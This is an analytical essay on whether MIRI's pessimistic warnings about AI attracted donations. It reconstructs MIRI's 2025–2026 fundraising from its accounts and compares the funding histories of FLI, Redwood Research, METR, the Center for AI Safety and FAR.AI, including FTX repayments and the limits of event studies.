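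When MIRI sought donations again in late 2025, it described the situation differently. It wrote that the default outcome is lethal but the situation is not hopeless, because nobody has built superintelligence yet and humanity can still stop. This is at least some evidence that MIRI thinks donors need hope as well as fear, although fundraisers for almost any cause would also end hopefully.

Few donors have explained their giving themselves. A MIRI staff member, commenting on the 2025 appeal (MIRI 2025), said that some donors are content to fund various experiments aimed at reducing the risk from superintelligence, even when it isn't clear how each one would lead to a result. Such donors are mostly trusting the people at MIRI, so another frightening or hopeless essay might not change how much they give.

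### Rewards that don't appear in MIRI's contributions

Warning about AI might bring in money that doesn't appear on MIRI's Form 990. In the *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* discussion, Yudkowsky mentioned a donor's one-off personal gift of cryptocurrency that didn't go through MIRI. As Yudkowsky understood it, the gift was partly meant to give the recipient enough savings to speak freely, or change their mind, more easily. It was a financial reward for somebody known for warning about AI, but also an explicit attempt to remove the incentive that critics complain about.

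Some rewards aren't financial. One commenter pointed out that some people treat Yudkowsky almost as a prophet, and Barnett thought people's views depend far more on their friends and colleagues than on money. Fame and influence could be good reasons to write an alarming op-ed even if donations fell afterwards, so a fall in donations can't show that the writers were sincere.

AI companies could also profit from these warnings. Techdirt quotes the journalist Brian Merchant's argument that OpenAI gains when people believe its technology could remake or destroy the world, since that makes the technology sound powerful. If so, MIRI's warnings might have helped raise money for the companies it wants to stop. The effect would show up in their investment rounds and sales, where it would be very hard to separate from the effect of better products.

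Frightened readers may also have given to other AI safety groups. This is quite plausible for 2023 and 2024, because MIRI had large reserves and wasn't holding appeals, while newer organizations were short of money. MIRI's accounts can't rule this out. The publicity could even have reduced MIRI's income by drawing attention to charities that its old donors liked better.

Finally, the essays could have led to donations years later. Someone whom "AGI Ruin" persuaded in 2022 might have waited for MIRI to ask, or might have been a student then and have a well-paid job now. But by the time MIRI asked again, in December 2025, the essays were more than three years old, AI had become far more capable, and Yudkowsky and Soares had published a bestselling book. Linking a late donation to the essays would therefore take more evidence than its timing, such as the donor's own explanation.

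## What brought the money back in 2025 and 2026?

Donations to MIRI recovered only when it asked for money. Contributions rose from $0.6 million in 2024 to $2.3 million in 2025, and the whole increase came from a single appeal in December. Early in 2026, two people gave another $12.9 million.

| When | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes out | – |
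| December 2025 | Donors give to MIRI's first fundraiser in six years | $1,802,437 |
| December 2025 | Their gifts secure SFF's matching grant | about $1.6 million |
| January 2026 | An anonymous donor offers to complete the fundraiser's goal | $2.9 million |
| Early 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz makes a gift | $10 million |

These amounts total about $16.3 million, 79% of it from Moskovitz and the anonymous donor. All of it came after the book, so this is the best evidence in MIRI's history that pessimism attracts donations. But it is hard to say how much the book contributed, because the appeal, the match and a shortage of reserves came within the same few months.

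### Where is the match in the accounts?

MIRI says the appeal raised $3.4 million, but its audit lists only $2,289,956 of gifts and grants for all of 2025, so at least $1.1 million of that must have been recorded in another year.

The missing money is almost certainly the matching funds. A charity claims these after each quarter by sending copies of its donors' receipts, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*. SFF then verifies the gifts before the funder pays, so matching funds for December gifts can't arrive until the following year.

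MIRI could arguably have counted the match in 2025, since donors had met the main condition by 31 December. But SFF calls its pledges non-binding and leaves the final decision to the funder, which gives an accountant a good reason to wait. MIRI evidently did wait, because the gifts and grants it was owed at the end of 2025 totaled $419,077, far less than the match.

MIRI's post gives two totals for the campaign, $3,402,437 and $3,409,437. They differ by $7,000 because MIRI rounded the Survival and Flourishing Fund's award to $1.6 million in one of them. The exact award was $1,607,000, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

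The award combined a matching pledge of $1,392,000 with a "speculation grant" of $215,000, which SFF makes before a funding round is complete. SFF attached matching conditions to some speculation grants. MIRI's was probably one of them, because MIRI told donors it would receive the $1.6 million only if they matched it.

The rest of the year's income can be roughly reconstructed:

| Step | Amount |
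|---|---|
| Gifts and grants in the 2025 audit | $2,289,956 |
| Subtract donors' gifts to the December appeal | −$1,802,437 |
| Everything else in 2025 | $487,519 |
| Subtract SFF's grant for the Eisenstat Research Program | −$296,500 |
| Remainder | $191,019 |

SFF recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat program and split it equally between MIRI and another charity, Ashgro. MIRI probably counted its half as income in 2025, since it had $306,500 of restricted grants that year and still held $192,911 for the program in December.

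The remainder is too small to include the $215,000 speculation grant, so MIRI probably counted at least part of that grant in 2026 as well. If so, it counted little or none of SFF's $1.6 million in 2025.

This reconstruction assumes that the auditors counted the full $1.8 million in 2025, as they probably did. MIRI's first tally, in January, was just over $1.6 million. It later added cheques that donors had posted before the deadline, employers' matching gifts and payments from donor-advised funds, all of which arrived in early 2026 but counted as December income. The auditors signed the accounts in July, after MIRI had added these payments.

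### What did the book bring in before the appeal?

The $191,019 is an upper limit on what the book could have raised before MIRI asked for money. Even if all of it arrived between the book's publication in mid-September and the start of December, which is very unlikely, it would have paid for about nine days of MIRI's work in 2025. If the Eisenstat grant belongs to a different year, the limit is $487,519, which is still less than MIRI received in 2024.

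MIRI's donor count shows a similar pattern. According to its list of top contributors, 4,872 people and organizations had ever given as of 30 April 2026, up from 4,813 earlier that month and 276 more than in November 2021. MIRI says 195 people gave for the first time during the December appeal. If the two counts are comparable, only about 81 new donors appeared in the rest of those four and a half years, which include the two essays, the op-ed and the book's first ten weeks or so on sale.

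So the book doesn't seem to have led many people to donate unprompted, though it may have made readers more willing to give when MIRI asked. Some readers may have known that an appeal was coming, since MIRI's staff had told supporters a year earlier that they could wait for one.

The book raised MIRI's income from book sales and royalties, which doesn't count as contributions, from $6,272 in 2024 to $377,593 in 2025.

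Advertising used up most of that income. MIRI spent $350,309 on it in 2025, up from $250 the year before. Its total outreach spending rose by about $2.0 million, to $3.8 million. Some of the increase must have gone to other projects, but it was more than donors gave to the December appeal before the match. With the match included, the appeal raised more than the increase in outreach spending. But the book was profitable on that basis only if it gets credit for every gift, including those from longtime supporters.

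Whether the book paid for itself depends mainly on why Moskovitz gave his $10 million. If the book also brought in that gift, its net return is far higher.

### Who gave in December?

MIRI says about 350 donors gave to the appeal, counting all anonymous donors as one. The 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money, or about $1.1 million. The 195 new donors gave 38%, or about $685,000, which is more than MIRI received from everyone in 2024.

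The new donors are the best sign that Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, or growing public alarm about AI, increased giving. In late December, a banner at the top of the book's website also linked to MIRI's fundraiser.

But some of these people would have been new donors even without the book. MIRI hadn't run an appeal since 2019, so anyone who became interested in its work over the next six years and waited to be asked would have first given in 2025. ChatGPT and its successors had also made many more people think about AI by then. MIRI hasn't published the share of new donors in its earlier appeals, so we can't tell whether 56% is unusual.

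The number of donors is also surprisingly ordinary. MIRI's appeals drew 358 donors in 2017 and 348 in 2018, without a bestselling book. The 2025 book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and MIRI says interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares had received millions of views. Even if those interviews had brought in all 195 new donors, that would be at most about one donor per 10,000 views.

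MIRI calls the appeal its largest ever, which is true only if matching money counts. Without the match, donors gave $1.8 million in 2025, less than the roughly $2.2 million that the 2017 appeal raised without the poker players' match. Adjusting for inflation would widen the gap.

Donors may also have been rewarding competence rather than responding to fear. In its appeal, MIRI presents the book as its main achievement of the year and lists its reviews, endorsements and effect on members of Congress. Someone who had been worried about AI since 2015 might have read this and concluded that MIRI had become good at public communication. A successful book with a more hopeful message might have persuaded that donor just as well.

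In the comments on MIRI's appeal, an employee called the book a "slam dunk" and cited it as an example of what donors' money had produced. One critic asked for a list of past projects with their budgets. Another objected that the book claims everyone will die, which is much narrower than saying AI will be hard to make safe. Yarrow Bouchard argued that the $6–10 million MIRI was seeking could otherwise go to the world's poorest people, to farm animals or to other AI safety groups.

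These commenters may never have been likely donors. The employee said MIRI had posted its appeal on the EA Forum mostly for the few readers who already liked its approach. Still, the objections show how a charity with an extreme message can lose some donations while attracting others, and the total reflects only the net effect.

### The last week of the year

Donations came in slowly until Christmas:

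| Period | Donations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before 25 December | $514,853 | 29% |
| 25–30 December | $705,157 | 39% |
| 31 December | $582,427 | 32% |

If the appeal began on 1 December, MIRI received an average of about $21,000 a day before Christmas and 27 times as much on the 31st. Some of the money listed under the 31st may be cheques and other late payments that MIRI later assigned to that date.

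Deadlines explain this pattern much better than the book or the news about AI does. The book had been on sale for more than three months, and the news didn't change 27-fold in a week. The appeal, the match and the US tax year all ended on 31 December, so the dates alone can't show which deadline mattered most.

There is better evidence that the match brought in donations. MIRI needed $1.6 million from donors to secure the full match, and its first count came to just over that amount. MIRI says many donors "rallied in the final stretch" to close the gap. Donors gave only 41% of the $4.4 million MIRI needed from them to reach its $6 million goal. If the match had made no difference, it would be a coincidence that the total landed so close to the amount needed to secure it.

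The match may not have caused all $1.6 million of donations, because SFF's rules allow a charity to claim matching funds for gifts that donors had planned before the match existed or made without hearing of it. Gifts from people who give to MIRI every December would have counted toward the total.

SFF's own money was probably not a reward for the book's success. SFF had expected to announce its awards by the end of September 2025, so its evaluators must have done much of their work before the book came out or soon after. Jaan Tallinn funded the round, and twelve evaluators, divided into three groups, scored the applications. The evaluators included Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, but their group contributed only $46,000 of MIRI's award. The other $1,561,000 came from a group focused on freedom.

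Agreeing to a match may also have increased MIRI's award. SFF's formula gives extra weight to applicants who accept matching pledges, because the pledges are meant to attract money from other donors. Applicants choose the matching rate and the deadline, so part of the rush on 31 December resulted from MIRI's own choices.

### Reserves and the $2.9 million gift

MIRI also had its best reason in years to ask for donations. With spending of about $8 million planned for 2026, it expected its reserves to fall $6 million short of its two-year target, so it set the fundraiser's goal at $6 million.

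The shortage seems to have mattered to the anonymous donor. According to MIRI, the donor got in touch in January and offered $2.9 million to complete the goal. By MIRI's count that month, the appeal and the match had raised about $3.2 million, leaving MIRI about $2.8 million short. The book may also have influenced the donor, but that wouldn't explain why the gift was so close to the amount MIRI still needed.

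This donor probably made the money in cryptocurrency. MIRI's list of its largest contributors now includes "a different anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor in 2026". The entry comes between Vitalik Buterin, who gave $5.4 million, and Tallinn, who gave $1.6 million, which is where a $2.9 million gift would appear if MIRI ranks its donors by size.

This could be true even if falling cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 reduced donations, as MIRI suggested they may have. Someone who bought ether years ago could still be rich enough to make a large gift after a bad quarter, while people who bought more recently might have lost money and given less.

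Few people gave cryptocurrency directly. MIRI received $118,510 of it in 2025, and even if all of that came in December, it made up less than 7% of the appeal, compared with 66% in 2017. MIRI may have lost some gifts because of the slump, but most of its crypto donors may already have stopped giving to it.

### Why did Moskovitz give $10 million?

In early 2026, Moskovitz gave MIRI more than the $5.7 million it had received from everyone in the previous four years. MIRI's shortage of reserves doesn't explain the gift well, because the $2.9 million had already taken MIRI past its $6 million goal, and his gift took the total far beyond its $10 million stretch target.

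Moskovitz doesn't appear to have explained the gift publicly. The closest he came was in November 2026, when Anthropic, an AI company he had helped fund, went public. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a *New York Times* article in which he said that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing".

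Moskovitz's statement is fairly close to what MIRI has been saying, so it's plausible that he gave because he shares its alarm. But he made it more than six months after the gift, and it doesn't mention MIRI or the book. He had also been worried about AI for years. If he already held this view in 2021, it can't explain why he made a large gift in 2026.

The way the money reached MIRI had clearly changed. Moskovitz's earlier support came through Open Philanthropy, where other people decided the amounts. The 2026 gift was in his own name and was larger than any of Open Philanthropy's grants. Perhaps Moskovitz became more pessimistic, or thought better of MIRI once it had turned from mathematics to public warnings. He may also have been willing to give more all along, but left the decision to people who were less impressed with MIRI. If so, he stopped relying on the same advisers, and the book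 changed nobody's mind about MIRI.

New wealth from AI companies is another possible cause, though the timing doesn't fit the simplest version of this explanation. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the next wave of money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) depended on two companies' stock market listings. MIRI had received its $10 million months earlier.

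Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had also transferred their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling them. A spokesman declined to name it. The gift to MIRI could have come from that nonprofit, or Moskovitz could have felt freer to give away the rest of his fortune because such valuable shares were already set aside for charity. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

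### How strong is the case for the book?

One could argue persuasively from these months that pessimism attracts money. MIRI's leaders made their bleakest claim to their largest audience yet. Within half a year, 195 people gave to MIRI for the first time and two others gave millions. MIRI's contributions for 2026 should be at least $14.3 million including the match, more than in any year except 2021. This time donors knew they were paying for warnings, because MIRI said in its appeal that it planned to expand them.

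No comparable donations followed the earlier publications, which also counts against the idea that frightening people was enough to bring in the money. If it were, the op-ed should have raised more than it did. The obvious difference in 2025 was that MIRI asked for donations and could point to a match and a budget gap. Its earlier appeals raised between $0.6 million and $2.5 million each, and the $1.8 million that donors gave in 2025 is well within that range. This suggests that an appeal can raise this kind of money without a book about extinction.

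The book could still have made the appeal more successful. MIRI had been out of touch with many donors for six years and had abandoned most of the research those donors had funded. Without the book, the appeal might have done much worse than the one in 2019. Nobody can check this from the accounts, but I think it's more likely than the book making no difference.

We can learn less from the two large gifts, because each depended on one person. MIRI says the anonymous donor wanted to complete the goal, so the appeal was at least partly responsible for the $2.9 million. If the book prompted the $10 million gift, that would be its greatest financial success, but the two may be unrelated. A short explanation from Moskovitz would clarify this more than any further analysis of the accounts.

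Donations at the end of 2026 may show more clearly how alarm about AI affects giving by itself. Posts on MIRI's updates page that autumn mention the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies, and a series of rogue AI incidents. MIRI was giving away 1,000 electronic copies of the book but doesn't appear to have announced another fundraiser by early December.

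MIRI has little need to raise more money. It had $12 million available at the end of 2025, and the match and the two large gifts bring that to about $26 million. If it spends the $8 million it budgeted for 2026, it will finish the year with roughly $18 million, again more than its two-year reserve target. A rise in small donations under those conditions would be hard to attribute to an appeal, a match or a shortage of money. MIRI plans to publish its accounts for the year in late 2027.

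## Did other AI safety nonprofits see the same rises and falls?

Most did not. Only the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns and makes grants on the risks of AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, had a peak like MIRI's in 2021. It owed that peak to Vitalik Buterin, who was also one of the donors behind MIRI's. The other groups' income depended mainly on when they started and when one or two large funders paid them. The groups with the bleakest public messages did not grow fastest after 2022.

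The table shows contributions in millions of dollars, except for figures marked R or G. R means total revenue, which can include other income. G means grants found in funders' filings, so the group may have received more.

| Group | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | 2.38 | 0.48 | 670.53 | 0.02 | 4.87 | 21.14 | 45.23 |
| Center for AI Safety | – | – | – | 6.66 | G 9.2 | R 10.24 | – |
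| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | – | – | – | – | 0.72 | – | – |
| Redwood Research | – | – | 13.90 | 11.97 | 9.40 | 0.01 | – |
| METR | – | – | – | – | – | 13.60 | – |
| FAR.AI | – | – | – | G 1.4 | R 8.1 | – | G 15.4 |

Most of the dashes mark years when a group did not exist or was part of another charity. The 2025 column is nearly empty because charities could file that year's returns as late as mid-November 2026.

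Redwood Research studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users. It reported contributions of $13,900,000 on its first return, for 2021, then $11,974,000 and $9,398,000, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. Nearly all of this money probably came from a few large grants, since hundreds of small gifts would rarely add up to such round numbers. In 2024, Redwood received $9,659.

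METR started 2024 with no net assets. Its net assets that December were $5,404,631, equal to its surplus for the year, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Several of its staff got about 30% of their 2024 pay from a related organization. If that was the Alignment Research Center, METR's former host, METR's accounts may cover only about eight months of normal work, and some of its $13.6 million may be money the center transferred to it.

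The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, received $6,658,500 in contributions in 2022, according to Cause IQ, which compiles data on nonprofits. The 2023 entry consists of two grants from Good Ventures, listed in Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety* gives total revenue for 2024 as $10,235,085. The center's separate policy arm, the Action Fund, received $718,870 in 2023, according to Cause IQ, and the main charity's figures don't include that money.

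FAR.AI's figures are the roughest. The 2023 total comes from Kindora, a fundraising-data site, and the other two come from Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, which adds up grants from funders' returns. A funder's tax year may end in June, so a grant can appear a year earlier or later than FAR.AI would record it. FAR.AI also does paid consulting, but its policy, set out in *We are committed to transparency*, caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of the total. If the cap already applied in 2023, at least $7.3 million of the $8.1 million came from other sources, most likely donors.

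Two other groups would be useful comparisons, but neither has a comparable income series. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, spent years as a project of the Center for Applied Rationality, so its early income is combined with the center's. Its own 2024 return lists expenses of only $818,217, according to Siviq. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, is probably the closest to MIRI in its message, but it started after the TIME op-ed, so its income can't be compared before and after the op-ed.

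### FLI's Shiba Inu tokens

In 2021 the developers of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency created largely as a joke, sent Buterin a huge amount of it without being asked. According to Buterin's later account, reported by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC (2026), he sold some for ether and gave half of the rest to FLI and half to CryptoRelief, a fund for India's Covid-19 crisis.

Such a gift was hard to value because the price of a joke coin can halve in a few days. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) reported an estimate of $1.2 billion for CryptoRelief's share, which was more than 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins plus some other joke tokens. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* lists FLI's contributions for the whole of 2021 as $670,530,459. Both figures could be fair, because the first included other tokens and each depends heavily on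 the date of valuation.

The bigger problem is that a coin's market price comes from trades that are tiny compared with trillions of coins. Selling that many would normally push the price down well before they were all sold. Buterin expected the charities to get $10–25 million at most, but he wrote in a March 2026 post that "they managed to cash out something like $500M."

Buterin could have meant both charities together. But FLI's accounts suggest that it raised about that much by itself:

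| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contributions FLI recorded in 2021 | $670,530,459 |
| Loss on assets it sold in 2021 | −$123,558,439 |
| Proceeds, if that loss was all on the tokens | $546,972,020 |
| Loss on assets it sold in 2022 | −$90,006,069 |
| Proceeds, if that loss was on the tokens too | $456,965,951 |

This treats all of the year's contributions as tokens, which is close enough, since FLI had never before received more than $3.3 million in a year. The higher estimate is probably more accurate. FLI earned $4.4 million in dividends and interest in 2022, so it had already put a lot of the money into ordinary investments, which did badly that year.

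Either way, line 1h overstates what FLI received by between $124 million and $214 million. The figure was reported correctly, because later losses don't change line 1h. MIRI's MKR tokens also brought in less than line 1h showed, but the shortfall was 3%, compared with at least 18% for FLI.

### Where did the money go?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had net assets of $537 million at the end of 2021 and less than $12 million at the end of 2022. In 2022 it gave $372.7 million to other charities and lost $150.8 million on investments, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*.

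The *2022 Annual Report* (2023) of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists income of about $10,000 and spending of $4.4 million, with the difference covered from an endowment. FLI's tax return for the same year lists $379 million in expenses. The annual report's spending figure is lower because it includes only the cost of "FLI activities", which leaves out nearly all of the grants.

The largest known grant, of $162,587,667, set up a related charity, the Lightcone Foundation, according to Kindora. (It has nothing to do with Lightcone Infrastructure.) Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but that must be wrong, because the foundation's 2022 return already lists revenue of $163.3 million, according to Siviq. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, also leads the foundation.

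The Lightcone Foundation now pays for most of FLI's work, and each payment appears on FLI's return as a new contribution:

| Year | FLI's contributions | From the Lightcone Foundation | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $21,898 | – | $21,898 |
| 2023 | $4,874,714 | $4,250,000 | $624,714 |
| 2024 | $21,136,620 | $21,050,000 | $86,620 |
| 2025 | $45,234,659 | $45,197,838 | $36,821 |

The 2025 split comes directly from FLI's audit for that year, which names the foundation. For the previous two years, FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* show donated investments of $4,250,000 and $21,050,000 without naming the donor, but Kindora lists two grants from the foundation for exactly those amounts. FLI's *Finances* is also consistent with this, as it puts 2024 income from individual and new donors at $85,000.

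With this correction, outside donations to FLI fell in both 2024 and 2025. Without it, FLI's contributions would appear to have more than quadrupled in 2024 and then more than doubled in 2025, the year of MIRI's book, which could be mistaken for evidence that fear of AI attracts donations. FLI was drawing on its savings to pay for a much larger programme, and its spending rose from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025.

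### What this does to a total for the field

A chart of the whole field's income has to avoid counting gifts to FLI twice. The 2021 total already includes Buterin's tokens, so the $70.5 million that came back to FLI through the Lightcone Foundation between 2023 and 2025 has to be subtracted. Any grants that FLI made to other groups on the chart, including MIRI, also have to be subtracted.

The second is to show 2021 with and without the gift. FLI, MIRI and Redwood together reported $710 million in contributions that year, 94% of it at FLI. In 2022, those three and the Center for AI Safety together reported $20 million. "Death with Dignity" and "AGI Ruin" were published that year, but the 97% fall had nothing to do with either essay.

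Without FLI and the two gifts MIRI received in May 2021, the fall becomes a 5% rise, from $19.2 million to $20.2 million. Even that rise depends on the Center for AI Safety, which was new and accounted for a third of the 2022 total. Much of the center's money may have come from a donor who was about to go bankrupt.

### Money from FTX

The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, made large grants to AI safety groups in 2022. After FTX collapsed that November, the people running its bankruptcy began trying to recover money for its customers and creditors, including money it had given away.

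Under US bankruptcy law, if a company was insolvent when it made a payment and got nothing of similar value in return, its estate can often reclaim the money for up to two years, even from a recipient who did nothing wrong. This makes charities vulnerable, because a donor almost by definition gets nothing of similar value in return for a gift.

Some groups agreed to return FTX money without waiting for a claim. The Alignment Research Center, where METR's team then worked, announced that it would return a $1.25 million grant, saying the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to pay the estate about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX entities in 2022.

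Repayments like these are hard to see in an income series. A charity that returns a gift in a later year normally records an expense or a loss in that year and leaves line 1h for the original year unchanged. The 2022 figure then includes money the charity didn't keep, and no later contributions figure falls to offset it. An outsider has to look for the repayment in the audit notes or among the expenses. If a charity decides before closing its books that it will have to return a gift, it may leave the gift out of income altogether, so two charities that received and repaid the same amounts can report different totals.

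The Center for AI Safety shows how much this can matter. In October 2023, FTX's estate told the bankruptcy court that the center had received $6.5 million from FTX between May and September 2022. The IRS received the center's 2022 return a few weeks later, according to Cause IQ, so its accountants had time to think about the claim. There are two natural readings of the $6,658,500 on that return:

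- The center counted the FTX money as income. It would then make up about 98% of the total, leaving only $158,500 from everyone else.
- The center left out most of the FTX money and counted a $5.16 million grant from Good Ventures, which Open Philanthropy had recommended around the time of FTX's collapse. Good Ventures' filings put the payment in 2023, but a charity can record an unconditional promise earlier.

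The total is too small to include both. On the first reading, the center's income excluding FTX grew from almost nothing in 2022 to $10.2 million in 2024. On the second, it already had several million dollars of lasting support in 2022 and grew much less. The table's 2023 entry would also be too high by $5.16 million, which would belong to 2022. Whether the center looks like one of the field's fastest-growing groups could easily depend on the reading.

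### Did the gloomiest groups grow fastest?

If pessimism attracts money, the groups with the bleakest messages should have grown faster than the others after 2022. Testing this means sorting groups by their public statements or goals rather than their staff's private opinions, because many people at quieter organizations also think disaster is quite likely.

MIRI is clearly the most extreme, since it tells donors that the default outcome is lethal. Neither FLI nor the Center for AI Safety said that disaster was nearly certain. FLI published an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause. That May, the Center for AI Safety organized a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

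The other three put their research first. FAR.AI says it wants AI systems to be trustworthy and beneficial to society, and it advises companies that build them. METR tests what AI models can do and whether that could be dangerous. Redwood designs safeguards for models that might not be trustworthy, so its work assumes a fairly alarming problem but also offers a way to address it.

| Group | Public position | 2022 ($ million) | 2024 ($ million) |
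|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Extinction by default; stop | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| FLI, without the Lightcone Foundation | Pause for six months | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Center for AI Safety | Extinction is a serious risk | 6.66 | 10.24 (revenue) |
| Redwood Research | Build safeguards | 11.97 | 0.01 |
| METR | Measure dangerous abilities | – | 13.60 |
| FAR.AI | Make AI trustworthy | 1.4 (grants) | 15.4 (grants, 2025) |

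The hypothesis predicts a different order. MIRI's contributions fell by 63%, while METR in its first year received about 23 times as much as MIRI. FAR.AI, which has one of the mildest messages of these groups, grew several-fold. FLI's outside donations rose from $22,000 to $87,000, an increase that one extra donor could easily explain.

Redwood's contributions fell by more than 99.9%, a far worse result than MIRI's, even though Redwood had published nothing like "Death with Dignity". So it would be just as wrong to conclude that moderate messages attract donations. If Redwood had published MIRI's message instead, someone would surely have cited this fall as proof that despair drives donors away.

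The table's groups are also less distinct than they look. In 2022 FLI ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for detailed visions of a good future with advanced AI, and paid for a screenwriting competition about hopeful futures. In spring 2023 it called for a pause. Someone who donated to FLI in 2023 might have been drawn by either the hopeful projects or the call for a pause.

### Why the comparison is so blurred

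One reason is that METR and FAR.AI were new. A new charity's income usually rises because it has just begun hiring and funders are paying for it to get started. MIRI was more than twenty years old in 2022. A fair test would compare MIRI with a moderate charity of the same age and size, but there isn't one in this group.

Reserves matter at least as much. Redwood had $8.3 million in net assets at the start of 2024 and spent $2.9 million that year, so it had little need for new grants. Redwood and MIRI each ended 2024 with savings worth a little over two years of spending, after their worst year for contributions on record. Because the two groups have very different messages, their similar reserves explain the low income better than either message does.

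Part of Redwood's decline also reflects a change in what its accounts covered. Until 2023 it ran Constellation, a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, and some of its funding was for that office. Constellation then became a separate organization. Redwood's total spending fell by 77% the next year, from $12.6 million to $2.9 million, and its income could have fallen too even if no funder had lost interest in either project.

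How much money a group can use also depends on the type of work it does. Experiments on large AI models require computing power and staff whom AI companies would also like to hire. Redwood, for example, paid its chief scientist about $315,000 in 2024. Publishing an essay, by contrast, costs almost nothing. A funder who thinks MIRI and METR are equally valuable might still give METR much more, because METR has more to spend it on.

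Groups also differ in whose money they will take. FLI refuses donations from large technology companies and from anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence, according to its current *Finances* page. FAR.AI charges such companies for advice. A group that wants to shut an industry down can hardly rely on it for funding, so pessimism may reduce a group's income regardless of how ordinary donors feel. Pessimistic groups can still receive such money, though. The OpenAI Foundation gave the Center for AI Safety $333,333 in 2024, a year after the center's statement about extinction.

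Reliance on one or two funders is probably the biggest obstacle. Good Ventures supplied $9.2 million of the $13.0 million in grants to the Center for AI Safety that Grantable found for 2023 and 2024. Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy, sat on Redwood's board until November 2023, and Ajeya Cotra, also on Open Philanthropy's staff, sat on it until August 2024. National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that manages donor-advised funds, made one grant of $14.4 million to FAR.AI, 94% of the grants recorded for 2025. The trust's filing does not name the person who recommended the grant.

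The six groups' incomes in the table are therefore far from independent measures of donors' opinions. If Open Philanthropy's staff preferred one approach to AI safety, several groups' incomes would change together. The totals would look the same whether the staff preferred that approach for its calmer message or because they thought its research was better. Open Philanthropy's early doubts about MIRI, at least, were mostly about its research, and they came years before MIRI became so pessimistic.

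### Did the alarm of 2023 help everyone?

Readers frightened by the TIME op-ed may have given to other groups while MIRI had ample reserves and was not appealing for donations. In that case, comparing MIRI's income with that of METR and FAR.AI would make pessimism look ineffective at raising money because it had raised so much for those two groups.

MIRI and the other groups together received $20.3 million in 2022 and $24.5 million in 2024, a rise of 21%, but without METR the total fell by 46%, to $10.9 million. Some of the apparent growth comes from the METR team leaving its host, the Alignment Research Center, whose accounts include the team's earlier funding. These totals leave out FAR.AI, whose 2024 figure is missing from the table, and the payments from the Lightcone Foundation.

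FAR.AI is better evidence. It went from about $1.4 million in traceable grants in 2022 to $8.1 million in revenue in 2023, the year the op-ed, the pause letter and the extinction statement came out. But the 2022 figure leaves out whatever donors gave to the project while it was still inside the Players Philanthropy Fund. According to Kindora, that fund has since passed $787,000 to FAR.AI, and at least some of this was probably money donors had given earlier.

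The size of the gifts is the main reason to doubt that public alarm was responsible. A frightened public would presumably send many modest donations, but the filings show a few very large grants from funders who had mostly been thinking about AI risk for years. The release of GPT-4 also gave them a reason to give more in 2023, regardless of press coverage. Public alarm could still have mattered indirectly, by making governments interested in the sort of testing METR does, which would have made METR look like a better investment.

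FLI, which had written one of the warnings itself, is the only nonprofit where something like a public response may be visible. Its donations from outside the Lightcone Foundation rose 29-fold, from $21,898 in 2022 to $624,714 in 2023, the year of the pause letter, though it was hardly asking for money. This is the best evidence in these accounts that an alarming publication brought in donations for its author, but a single rich supporter could also have produced the increase. The 2023 amount was still less than FLI had received in any year from 2015 to 2019, when its contributions were always above $2 million, and by 2024 outside donations had dropped by 86%.

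## How much can so few yearly figures prove?

MIRI's yearly figures can't show whether pessimism attracts or repels donors. Contributions fell in both 2022 and 2023, and two years picked at random would do as badly only about 3% of the time. But that result depends on a few large gifts. The effects researchers have measured at other charities would also be too hard to detect here, because MIRI's contributions typically rise or fall by 44% from one year to the next.

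### Event studies

An event study compares what happened just after an event with what would have been expected without it. Economists mostly use the method on share prices. If a company's shares rise 4% on the day it announces a merger, and the rest of the market's movement would have predicted a 1% rise, the economist attributes the other 3 percentage points to the announcement. Likewise, an essay's effect on donations is what the charity received minus what it would have received anyway.

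The method works best over short periods, because more unrelated events happen over long ones. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, calculated that if an event raises share prices by 10% on one known day, a sample of six companies is enough to detect it practically every time. If the same rise is spread over six months, even a sample of 200 companies is enough only 65% of the time. *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (2023) recommends keeping the period as short as possible. By comparison, each of MIRI's tax returns covers twelve months, and the sample is a single organization.

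Yearly totals also combine events that an analyst would want to separate, such as the two essays of 2022. Most of a year's gifts may arrive in December, long after the event being studied. The December 2025 appeal, for example, brought in 79% of that year's contributions.

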